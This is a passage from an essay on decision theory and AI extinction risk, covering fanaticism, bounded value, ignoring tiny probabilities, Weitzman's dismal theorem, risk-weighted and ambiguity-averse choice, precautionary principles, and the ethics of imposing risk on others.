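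### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Few philosophers have openly defended fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022) does so in *In defense of fanaticism*, using the case of a donor with $2,000. The donor can either save one person from malaria with certainty or pay for research into a speculative kind of computer that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson thinks the donor should choose the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

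He admits that this sounds absurd but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In studies he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who ignores a 1% risk. They are much weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, which is far smaller than any the studies tested.

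His most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you reject fanaticism, and think that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain. The total value of the world also depends on how well people lived in the Indus Valley over 3,000 years ago, which you know little about and cannot change. Saving one life brings the world up to a given total only if the rest of the world falls short by the value of one life or less. The gamble can make up a far larger shortfall, but succeeds only one time in a billion. If you are uncertain enough about the past, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total. Such an option is said to stochastically dominate the other, and nearly all decision theorists agree that you should prefer it.

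So you should take the gamble. But you also know that if historians discovered exactly how good life in the Indus Valley was, you would go back to thinking the gamble no better than saving one life, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. His argument requires uncertainty about the past to have a fat tail, which means that extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme, so an ordinary bell curve would not be enough. The uncertainty also has to be very wide, with a typical spread of about a billion lives in this example.

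In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not the computer scientist Stuart Russell) found that fanatics are inconsistent in the same way. His argument uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two lives saved for heads on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected lives must therefore prefer playing the game to receiving any prize it could give.

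Now suppose there are two separate games, and the second always pays one extra life, so it is clearly the better choice. If the second game then pays 17 lives, the fanatic would rather have the first, whose result is still unknown. The same is true of every other possible result, so the fanatic chooses the second game knowing that they will wish they had the first. Jeffrey Russell concluded that Wilkinson's argument cannot be sound, because its general principles contradict fanaticism. He didn't conclude that fanaticism is false, and wrote that every consistent view he could find was very strange.

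A related argument starts from the principle that events in ancient Egypt should make no difference to what we do now. Russell showed that the fully general version of this principle is also inconsistent with fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that the simple argument fails but thinks a more careful one survives. Restricting the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes would avoid the contradiction, but Russell doubted that anyone could justify it for those gambles without also justifying it for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

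Tarsney prefers a middle position, on which reason neither requires nor forbids fanaticism. A person may decline to rank the tiny chance against the certain good. This avoids the worst consequences of both extremes but gives little help to a government that has to choose.

### Putting a limit on value

A common way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose that the badness of N deaths is N/(N + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. The loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives has a badness of almost 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it has a badness of about one in a billion, the same as ten certain deaths. Without the limit, the same risk would be as bad as 100 million certain deaths.

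Such a limit is plausible for money, as in Howard's pill example, but much less plausible for lives, because death seems as bad for the ten-billionth person to die as for the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad things can get.

A limit on badness also encourages reckless gambles once losses are large. On the scale above, losing 10 trillion lives for certain has a badness of 0.999. A gamble with a 99.8% chance of losing 10<sup>17</sup> lives and a 0.2% chance of losing none has an expected badness of 0.998. Someone who uses this scale should choose the gamble, although it will almost certainly kill 10,000 times as many people.

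The badness of one death also depends on how many other deaths there have been. About 100 billion people have died so far. If those deaths count towards N, each further death is only about 1/120 as bad as it would be otherwise. A person deciding how much to spend on an ambulance would then need to know how many deaths there had been in ancient Egypt, or in distant galaxies.

Someone who thinks value is limited may still be unsure. Beckstead and Thomas consider people who handle this doubt by taking a weighted average of moral theories. If any theory with a positive weight puts no limit on value, the average has no limit either, and the person becomes reckless after all. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason not to average theories that way.

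### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The other main way to stop tiny chances from settling decisions is to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000. This was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, which Buffon thought such men never worried about. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested a far lower cut-off of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is still high enough to justify refusing Pascal's mugger.

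Monton defends this on the grounds that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who takes many similar gambles, because the results average out, but nobody can take enough one-in-a-quadrillion gambles in a lifetime to be likely to win one. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions should be judged by what everyone's choices achieve together. If a billion people each take an independent one-in-a-billion gamble, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That reply is reasonable for odds of one in a billion, but not for 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. It also doesn't apply to human extinction, which can happen only once, so the results cannot average out.

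Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that people have limited time and cannot calculate every probability exactly, so any practical rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the cut-off. If we may ignore chances below 1 in a million, and must tolerate small errors in applying that rule, we may also ignore chances below 2 in a million, then 3 in a million, and eventually chances of any size.

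A more practical problem is that anyone can split a risk into pieces that each fall below the cut-off. If each of an airliner's 100 possible catastrophic faults is at its limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, their total risk is 1 in 10 million. An engineer with a cut-off of 1 in 100 million per flight-hour would ignore every one of these faults and conclude that the plane cannot crash. Risks can also be split by time. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which is 12 times Buffon's cut-off, but the equivalent yearly risk of 1 in 64,000 is well below it.

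The philosopher Petra Kosonen has raised a similar problem for people acting together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a million launch sites can each fire one missile with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deflecting it. If all of them fire, the chance of success is 99.995%. But operators who follow Buffon would each see no point in firing, so none would. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging, but argues that it doesn't remove the case for protecting the far future.

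Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair: a person starts with the worst possible outcome and works upwards, ignoring outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the cut-off. Splitting a disaster into less likely versions then makes no difference, because their probabilities are added together. But the repair gives very strange results near the cut-off. One death with a probability just above it would count as worse than human extinction with a probability just below it.

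### The dismal theorem

Economists ran into a similar problem when studying climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard asked how much people should give up now to have one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. He proved that under some common assumptions the amount is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

His argument assumes that economic growth follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's spread, they could treat an extreme collapse as practically impossible. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than their sample suggests. Allowing for this gives the forecast a fat tail. The table compares the cases of known and estimated spread, using 11 observations and measuring distance in units of the spread.

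| Distance below the expected result | Chance of a worse result, width known | Chance of a worse result, width estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Economists often assume that an extra dollar becomes 100 times more valuable to a person each time their consumption falls by a factor of ten. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2, one of the values in Jones's models. Under this assumption, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

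The expected value of a future dollar is the sum of its value at each level of consumption multiplied by the probability of that level. Growth compounds, so equal steps down the tail divide consumption by equal factors. After consumption has fallen tenfold ten times, an eleventh tenfold fall makes a dollar 100 times more valuable, but with 11 observations it makes the outcome only about three times less likely. Each further step therefore adds more to the total than the one before, and the total is infinite. If the distribution's width were known, the probabilities would eventually fall much faster than the value of a dollar rises, and the total would be finite. With more data, the probabilities keep pace with the value of a dollar until further down the tail, but the total is still infinite.

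William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who valued consumption that way would pay almost anything to avoid even a minute chance of losing all of it, for example to an asteroid, and nobody does. He also argued that a climate catastrophe in his own model required several things to go wrong together, including strong warming, very steep damage and no effective policy response. People would have decades to notice the problem and change course.

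Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount either. He limited the result with the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If people will accept a small risk of death for money, death cannot be infinitely bad for them. That sets a floor on the levels of consumption that matter, because people below it are no better off than dead.

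The limit makes the answer finite, but the answer can still vary enormously. In Jones's model with a relative risk aversion of 2, life stops being worth living when consumption falls to a seventh of its present level, and an extra dollar is then worth 49 times what it is now. On Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, that level is about 1/47,000 of present consumption, and an extra dollar is then worth about 2 billion times what it is now. Economists have almost no evidence about how people would value money at such low levels of consumption. Weitzman therefore concluded that a standard cost-benefit analysis can look precise while depending mainly on how its author treats extreme, unlikely outcomes.

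Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on an unrealistic assumption, but Weitzman's practical warning still holds because the probabilities that worried him were not tiny. He estimated very roughly that, on the path the world was then following, there was about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C.

### Where does "tiny" begin?

Estimates of several percent don't raise the problem of fanaticism. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the argument against taking that risk doesn't depend on counting 10<sup>17</sup> future people. Limiting how bad an outcome can count as being, or ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, hardly weakens the argument. On the limited scale used above, a 10% risk of killing eight billion people is as bad as 465 million certain deaths, and no serious cut-off is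 anywhere near 10%.

| Probability | Buffon's cut-off (1 in 10,000) | Monton's cut-off (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate, over 10% in a decade | counts | counts |
| Sceptics' median, 0.12% by 2100 | counts | counts |
| Stuart Russell's stricter limit, 10<sup>−9</sup> a year | ignored | counts |
| Kent's limit, 10<sup>−15</sup> a year | ignored | counts |
| Pascal's mugger, 10<sup>−16</sup> | ignored | ignored |

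Some tiny probabilities measure how much one person can change a large risk. For example, an engineer's resignation might lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. Tarsney argues that this differs from the donor's choice, in which success itself is almost impossible. Someone deciding whether to vote is in the engineer's position, since their candidate may have a 50% chance of winning and one vote raises it very slightly. Tarsney thinks people should care about how likely the good result is, rather than the chance that they personally caused it. He also shows that neither a limit on value nor the repaired cut-off reliably rules out making sacrifices for such small changes. A 10% probability of extinction is far above the cut-off, so lowering it to 9.9999% still counts. People who dismiss the engineer's resignation as Pascal's mugging therefore need a different reason, such as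 doubting that it would have even that small effect.

The problem becomes serious when someone has to set a limit on extinction risk. A yearly extinction risk of 10<sup>−9</sup> means eight expected deaths a year among people alive now. A regulator who values preventing a death at £2 million would pay £16 million a year to remove the risk, which is too little to justify banning a useful technology. Including 10<sup>17</sup> future lives raises that to £200 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output. At this level of risk, a person's views on fanaticism and future generations can decide whether the technology goes ahead.

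It is also doubtful that anyone could show that a real project met a limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion.

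## Do risk aversion and precaution justify a stricter limit?

A 10% risk is too large to raise the problem of fanaticism, but people can still doubt that expected utility is the right way to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a government is deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence. It gives disaster a value of 0, the status quo 0.85 and success 1, and puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Building then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, which is more than 0.85. A government that maximises expected utility will therefore allow it, as it would at any risk below 15%. A more cautious government might refuse because it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or because it doesn't trust the 10% estimate.

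### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

Diminishing returns can justify turning down a fair bet for money. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can also reasonably be cautious about risk itself. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates Buchak's view with a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems sensible. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, because she would enjoy the hundredth new species as much as the first.

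Buchak's alternative is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. If three outcomes have utilities u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and u<sub>3</sub>, from worst to best, the gamble is worth

u<sub>1</sub> + r(P<sub>2</sub>)(u<sub>2</sub> − u<sub>1</sub>) + r(P<sub>3</sub>)(u<sub>3</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>),

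where P<sub>2</sub> is the chance of getting at least u<sub>2</sub>, and P<sub>3</sub> is the chance of getting u<sub>3</sub>. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p<sup>2</sup>, so that an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

With that weighting, the birdwatcher values the risky reserve at 25 species and chooses the safe one. A government with the same attitude values building superintelligence at 0 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 1 = 0.81, which is less than 0.85, so it refuses to build it.

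The next table applies the theory to this example and to gambles from the comparison of flights, surgery and AI. It treats each life expectancy as if everyone lived exactly that long.

| Gamble | Highest acceptable risk, expected utility | With r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> | With r(p) = p<sup>3</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight for a holiday | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 14,600 | 1 in 21,900 |
| The government's choice | 15% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
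| AI with modest medical benefits | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| AI that cures ageing, discounted at 3% | 44% | 25% | 18% |
| AI that cures ageing | 97% | 83% | 69% |

For small risks, squaring the probability of success halves the limit. Risk aversion of this kind can therefore reverse a close decision, but it can't bring Bostrom's limits anywhere near those for airliners. Even with discounting, someone who expected AI to cure ageing would need an exponent of about 5.5 to refuse a 10% risk. That exponent would also mean valuing a 50% chance of a prize at only 2% of the prize.

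### Is this kind of caution rational?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. In each choice, you draw one of 100 lottery tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
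| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), no assignment of utilities to the prizes can fit both preferences. Buchak's theory can accommodate them. For example, if $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, someone who squares the probabilities values A at 1, B at 0.990, C at 0.012 and D at 0.020. Buchak thinks these preferences are reasonable because people may care about a gamble as a whole, including whether it guarantees a minimum.

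Her critics appeal to the sure-thing principle, which is that an event should not affect the choice between two options that have the same result in it. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Some defenders of expected utility accept the common preferences but describe the outcomes differently. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 90 gets nothing and also regrets giving up a certain million, which makes that outcome worse than the "nothing" in D. This explanation works fairly well for lotteries. But nobody would be left after human extinction to regret the decision, so regret gives a government no extra reason to refuse AI.

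A more practical objection concerns choices made in stages. Suppose someone who prefers A to B can first find out, for free, whether her ticket is numbered 90 or above. If it isn't, she gets $1 million either way. If it is, B gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Squaring that probability, she values B at 1.65 and A at 1, so she will choose B. Finding out therefore gives her the same prospects as choosing B at the start, which she likes less than A, so she would pay not to be told. Buchak replies that free information carries some risk of being misleading. Even so, her theory could make a government reject useful safety research, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply it to AI. The government could avoid this by committing to a plan before the results came in, but it would then have to keep to a plan it no longer liked.

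### When survival could be worse than extinction

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome favours caution about extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes a civilisation with a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100, where extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of its future is 40. But someone who gives the dystopia extra weight by squaring the probability of utopia values that future at −100 + 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 200 = −2, and would prefer extinction.

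Pettigrew uses this feature of the theory to challenge the usual case for preventing extinction. He gives a long happy future a value of 10<sup>19</sup> and a probability of one in a million, and a long miserable future a value of −10<sup>19</sup> and a probability of one in a billion. In his example, a donation to a charity that works for a long happy future raises the chance of that future by 3 in 10 billion. But keeping humanity alive also keeps bad futures possible, so he assumes the donation raises the chance of the miserable future by 1 in 10 billion.

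Under expected utility, the donation gains 3 billion units from the happy future and loses 1 billion from the miserable one. If the donor squares the probabilities, the gain shrinks to about 6,000 because the happy future is so unlikely, while the loss grows to 2 billion, so the donor would do better to support a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew gets the same result for any weighting r(p) = p<sup>n</sup> with n above 1.5.

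The result depends heavily on how unlikely he thinks the happy future is. If its chance were 50% instead of one in a million, the risk-weighted gain would be 3 billion, more than the loss, and preventing extinction would again be the better choice. Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of his premises is wrong. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude.

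Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, including war and reckless AI development, would also make misery more likely. This convincingly answers the practical recommendation, but it doesn't explain why a theory of rational choice should rank extinction above a 70% chance of utopia.

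Anyone applying Buchak's theory to AI must also choose an exponent on behalf of billions of people whose attitudes to risk differ. Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude, we should use the most cautious one that is still reasonable. Pettigrew would give cautious people more weight without letting them decide everything. Both proposals are difficult to apply to future generations, because today's choices affect who will be born and how cautious they will be. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* concludes that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects those attitudes and works when the population can vary.

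### Refusing because the probability is unknown

The government might also refuse because nobody has good grounds for saying 10%. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

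No single estimate of the number of black balls can justify both preferences. Someone who prefers red to black must think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think there are more than 30. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this preference a mathematical form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Under their rule, a person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution the evidence allows, then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In Ellsberg's example, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for black. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore produces both common preferences.

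Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a set of axioms. The most distinctive, uncertainty aversion, is that people like to hedge between uncertain bets. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. They may reasonably prefer that to choosing either colour without the toss.

Suppose the government knows only that the chance of disaster lies between 0.1% and 20%. The expected utility of building is then between 0.80 and 0.999. A government that follows maxmin expected utility refuses, because the lowest value is below 0.85. It would accept if the range ended at 14%, even with no other evidence that AI was safer.

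The decision therefore depends only on the most pessimistic estimate that the government takes seriously. Including Yampolskiy's 99.99% would reduce the value of building almost to zero, however many experts disagreed with him. The government would need a standard of evidence for deciding which estimates to include, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that standard too.

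Less extreme rules also take account of the better possibilities. One uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, and under it the government should build if the highest gets more than about a quarter of the weight. Another uses a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the one based on the government's best estimate of the risk. If that estimate is 5%, it gives building an expected utility of 0.95, and the government should build if that figure gets more than a third of the weight.

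Given this range of risks, ambiguity aversion can justify a cautious government's refusal to build, but it doesn't prove that a bolder government would be making a mistake by building. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither building nor refusing passes this test, because building is worse than refusing if the risk is 20% but better if it is 0.1%.

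### Many people dying together

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney examined how fairness affects preferences about deadly risks. A town of 1,000 people could face three different risks, each with an expected death toll of one. In the first, exactly one person, whom nobody can yet identify, is certain to die. In the second, each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In the third, which is most like an extinction risk, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the whole town dies together.

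| Situation | Chance of no deaths | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain death | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Independent risks | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Shared risk | 99.9% | 0 | 0.1%, all 1,000 |

A person who is averse to catastrophes prefers one certain death to the independent risks, and strongly prefers either to the shared risk. Keeney showed that this attitude conflicts with a wish to spread risk fairly. If one of two people faces certain death and the other is safe, exactly one will die. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying seems fairer, but it creates a one in four chance that both die.

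*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports that a majority of the members of the public asked about Keeney's comparison preferred to avoid the catastrophe. This is evidence about what people want, at least for the alternatives they saw, but it doesn't show that they would accept more deaths overall to avoid a catastrophe.

A government that is averse to catastrophe can set a stricter limit within expected utility theory by giving the disaster a lower value. If it lowers the value from 0 to −1, the expected utility of building falls to 0.80 and the highest acceptable risk falls from 15% to 7.5%. Regulators make a similar judgement when they choose the slope of an F-N line. But the original 0 may already reflect how bad it is for everyone to die at once, in which case lowering it would count the same concern twice.

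### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before scientists have established that something is harmful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces some of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe harm.

The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) calls this little more than a truism, since no reasonable person would demand complete certainty before acting. For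 AI, it would mean that the lack of a reliable estimate of p(doom) does not justify refusing to fund safety research.

Stefánsson contrasts this with a stronger version of the precautionary principle from the risk researcher Terje Aven. Under Aven's version, if an activity could have serious consequences and these are scientifically uncertain, people should take precautions or not carry out the activity at all. The precautions don't have to be cost-effective. This version could support halting AI development, but it doesn't specify how much precaution would be enough to let the work continue.

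### When to plan for the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one precise version of strong precaution. Under maximin, the government should refuse to build, because its worst outcome is 0 if it builds and 0.85 if it doesn't. Maximin ignores probabilities, so this holds even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion.

Few people would follow maximin everywhere, as they could never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to situations that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's work on justice:

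- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes
- the decision maker cares little about gaining more than maximin guarantees
- the other options could have outcomes that one can hardly accept

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Jeroen Hopster, who works on precaution under climate uncertainty, writes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this.

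Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and the first is at least arguable. The main obstacle is the second, which requires that people care little about the possible gains. A healthy person who is content with the world might care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone with an incurable disease would care a great deal. In the government's example, success is worth 0.15 more than the status quo, which is not a trivial gain.

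In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that Gardiner's conditions for maximin make the choice too easy, because anyone would give up a trivial benefit to avoid a possible catastrophe. Real precautions are expensive. A society that applied maximin to 1,000 dangers of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a less severe danger with a 90% chance of happening.

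Sunstein nevertheless defends maximin against the common objection that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Critics imagine a person who turns down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a one in a million chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown, and in this example they are known. He concedes that the objection can succeed when people know that the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. For the same reason, a government that is confident the risk from AI lies between 0.1% and 20% does not need plain maximin and can use maxmin expected utility.

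He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', the options offer roughly similar gains, and caution doesn't require extreme sacrifices. He warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This supports strict safety requirements more clearly than a permanent ban, because a ban would give up all the gains.

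Some of the case for special precautions doesn't depend on maximin. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may also delay precautions because they would have to pay for them now, while the benefits would come much later. These are reasons to calculate expected losses properly and act on them, which someone who maximises expected utility should already want to do.

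### Catastrophe on both sides

The main objection in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002) is that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. If superintelligence could prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, a government that refused to build it would also risk catastrophe. The worst outcome would have a value of 0 under either choice, so maximin would give the government no reason to prefer one over the other.

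Maxmin expected utility can even favour building. Suppose that without superintelligence there is an unknown chance, of up to 10%, of a catastrophe that superintelligence would prevent. Refusing is then worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 in the worst case, while building is still worth 0.80 in its worst case, so a government that is averse to ambiguity should build.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, argues that people who use maximin must apply it equally to all the options and leave out remote possibilities. This avoids paralysis when only one option carries a realistic threat. But people who believe that both building AI and not building it could realistically lead to catastrophe will still have to compare how likely those catastrophes are. A government can also get the answer it wants by listing the dangers of building AI in detail and describing the alternative only as "no change".

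### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

Most defenders of the precautionary principle accept that a large enough benefit can justify some increase in catastrophic risk. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support for its benefits despite the warnings. He argues that a rule that permits such trade-offs but sets a firm limit on them runs into one of two problems.

Suppose a regulator ignores small increases in risk but forbids any increase of one percentage point or more, whatever the benefit. An AI company with one model proposes a second that would add 0.6 points to the risk of disaster and bring large benefits, and the regulator judges it at least as good as the first. The company then proposes a third model, with another 0.6 points of risk and more benefits, and the regulator judges it at least as good as the second. But the third model is 1.2 points riskier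 than the first, so the regulator must judge it worse than the first. These judgements violate transitivity, the principle behind the argument about the devil's tickets.

The regulator could instead limit the total risk, for example to 1%. This avoids the first problem, but two unrelated projects might each carry a 0.6% risk and be worth approving separately, yet together carry a risk of about 1.2% and exceed the limit. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator could not safely judge projects one at a time and would have to consider together all the projects it might ever face.

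The second problem is less damaging. An AI regulator could divide a total risk among the projects it expected, as aviation regulators divide one among possible faults, though it would have to guess the number of projects. Regulators have no comparable way to handle judgements that form a cycle.

These arguments build on an earlier proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejects some of Peterson's premises, including the assumption that ordinary benefits can exactly balance an increased risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson's argument needs only the weaker assumption that some benefit can at least make up for some increase in that risk. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart extends Peterson's results to cases where people lack probabilities or cannot fully compare the values at stake.

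A decision maker could instead compare options first by their risk of catastrophe, and consider ordinary benefits only to break ties. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that this rule either permits circular choices, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to the smallest difference in value. For example, if a catastrophe begins at a million deaths, preventing the millionth death would matter more than any ordinary benefit, but preventing the one before it would not.

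Several more modest versions of the precautionary principle are still defensible. The Rio version is consistent because it calls only for cost-effective measures. Gardiner's is defensible where all his conditions hold, and Stefánsson's results don't apply when people cannot even say which outcomes are more likely. Stefánsson also sets aside versions about what people should believe rather than what they should choose, such as requiring strong evidence before accepting that a new technology is safe.

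That last version is close to how regulators license reactors and airliners, and it seems the most useful one for AI. Under it, a range of 0.1% to 20% would count against approval without anyone having to prove that the true risk was 20%. The regulator would still need to decide how low the risk had to be and justify that limit on separate grounds.

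## Who may accept the risk for everyone, and what limits exist for AI?

A regulator who sets a limit on AI risk accepts that much risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it and who, unlike passengers, can't avoid it by choosing not to travel. Even if a 1% risk of extinction were a good bet for humanity as a whole, someone would still have to explain what entitles a company or government to take it.

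### Putting other people at risk

People may impose some risks on others without asking, such as the slight danger that driving to work poses to pedestrians. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes this acceptable.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raised two objections to letting people endanger others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. People would live in fear of injury even if they knew they would be compensated, and money cannot make up for some harms. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a company has no financial reason to fear lawsuits over an extinction. Dario Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but he says that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both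 points.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If we ban someone with epilepsy from driving, for example, we gain safety by taking away an ordinary and important part of his life, so we should compensate him. Nozick did not extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on other people. Building superintelligence is not an ordinary part of anyone's life, so on this principle a government that stopped a company from doing it would probably owe the company nothing.

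The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of accepting risk, he argued that others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Road traffic can pass this test, because most people who face its dangers also benefit from it. AI might pass if everyone shared its benefits. Hansson would have to reject even a 1% risk from an AI that extended the lives of only 5% of people, because the rest would gain nothing. Bostrom's simplest model, by contrast, would allow a risk of up to 63%. But Hansson's test sets no minimum for each person's advantage, so it gives no numerical limit on risk.

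Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. They compare individuals' objections and don't add them up. They disagree about whether to judge those objections before or after people know who is harmed.

Suppose a vaccine spares each of a million children a week of illness, but gives each a 1 in a million chance of dying and losing 70 years of life. Before vaccination, each child expects to lose about 37 minutes of life and avoid a week of illness, so nobody can reasonably object. But there is a 63% chance that at least one child will die, and that child's loss would be far greater than anyone else's week of illness. A contractualist who judges after the event may therefore have to forbid the vaccine, and perhaps also flights over houses. One who judges before the event may have to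 allow a lottery that picks a few people for deadly medical experiments, if the research improves everyone's chances overall.

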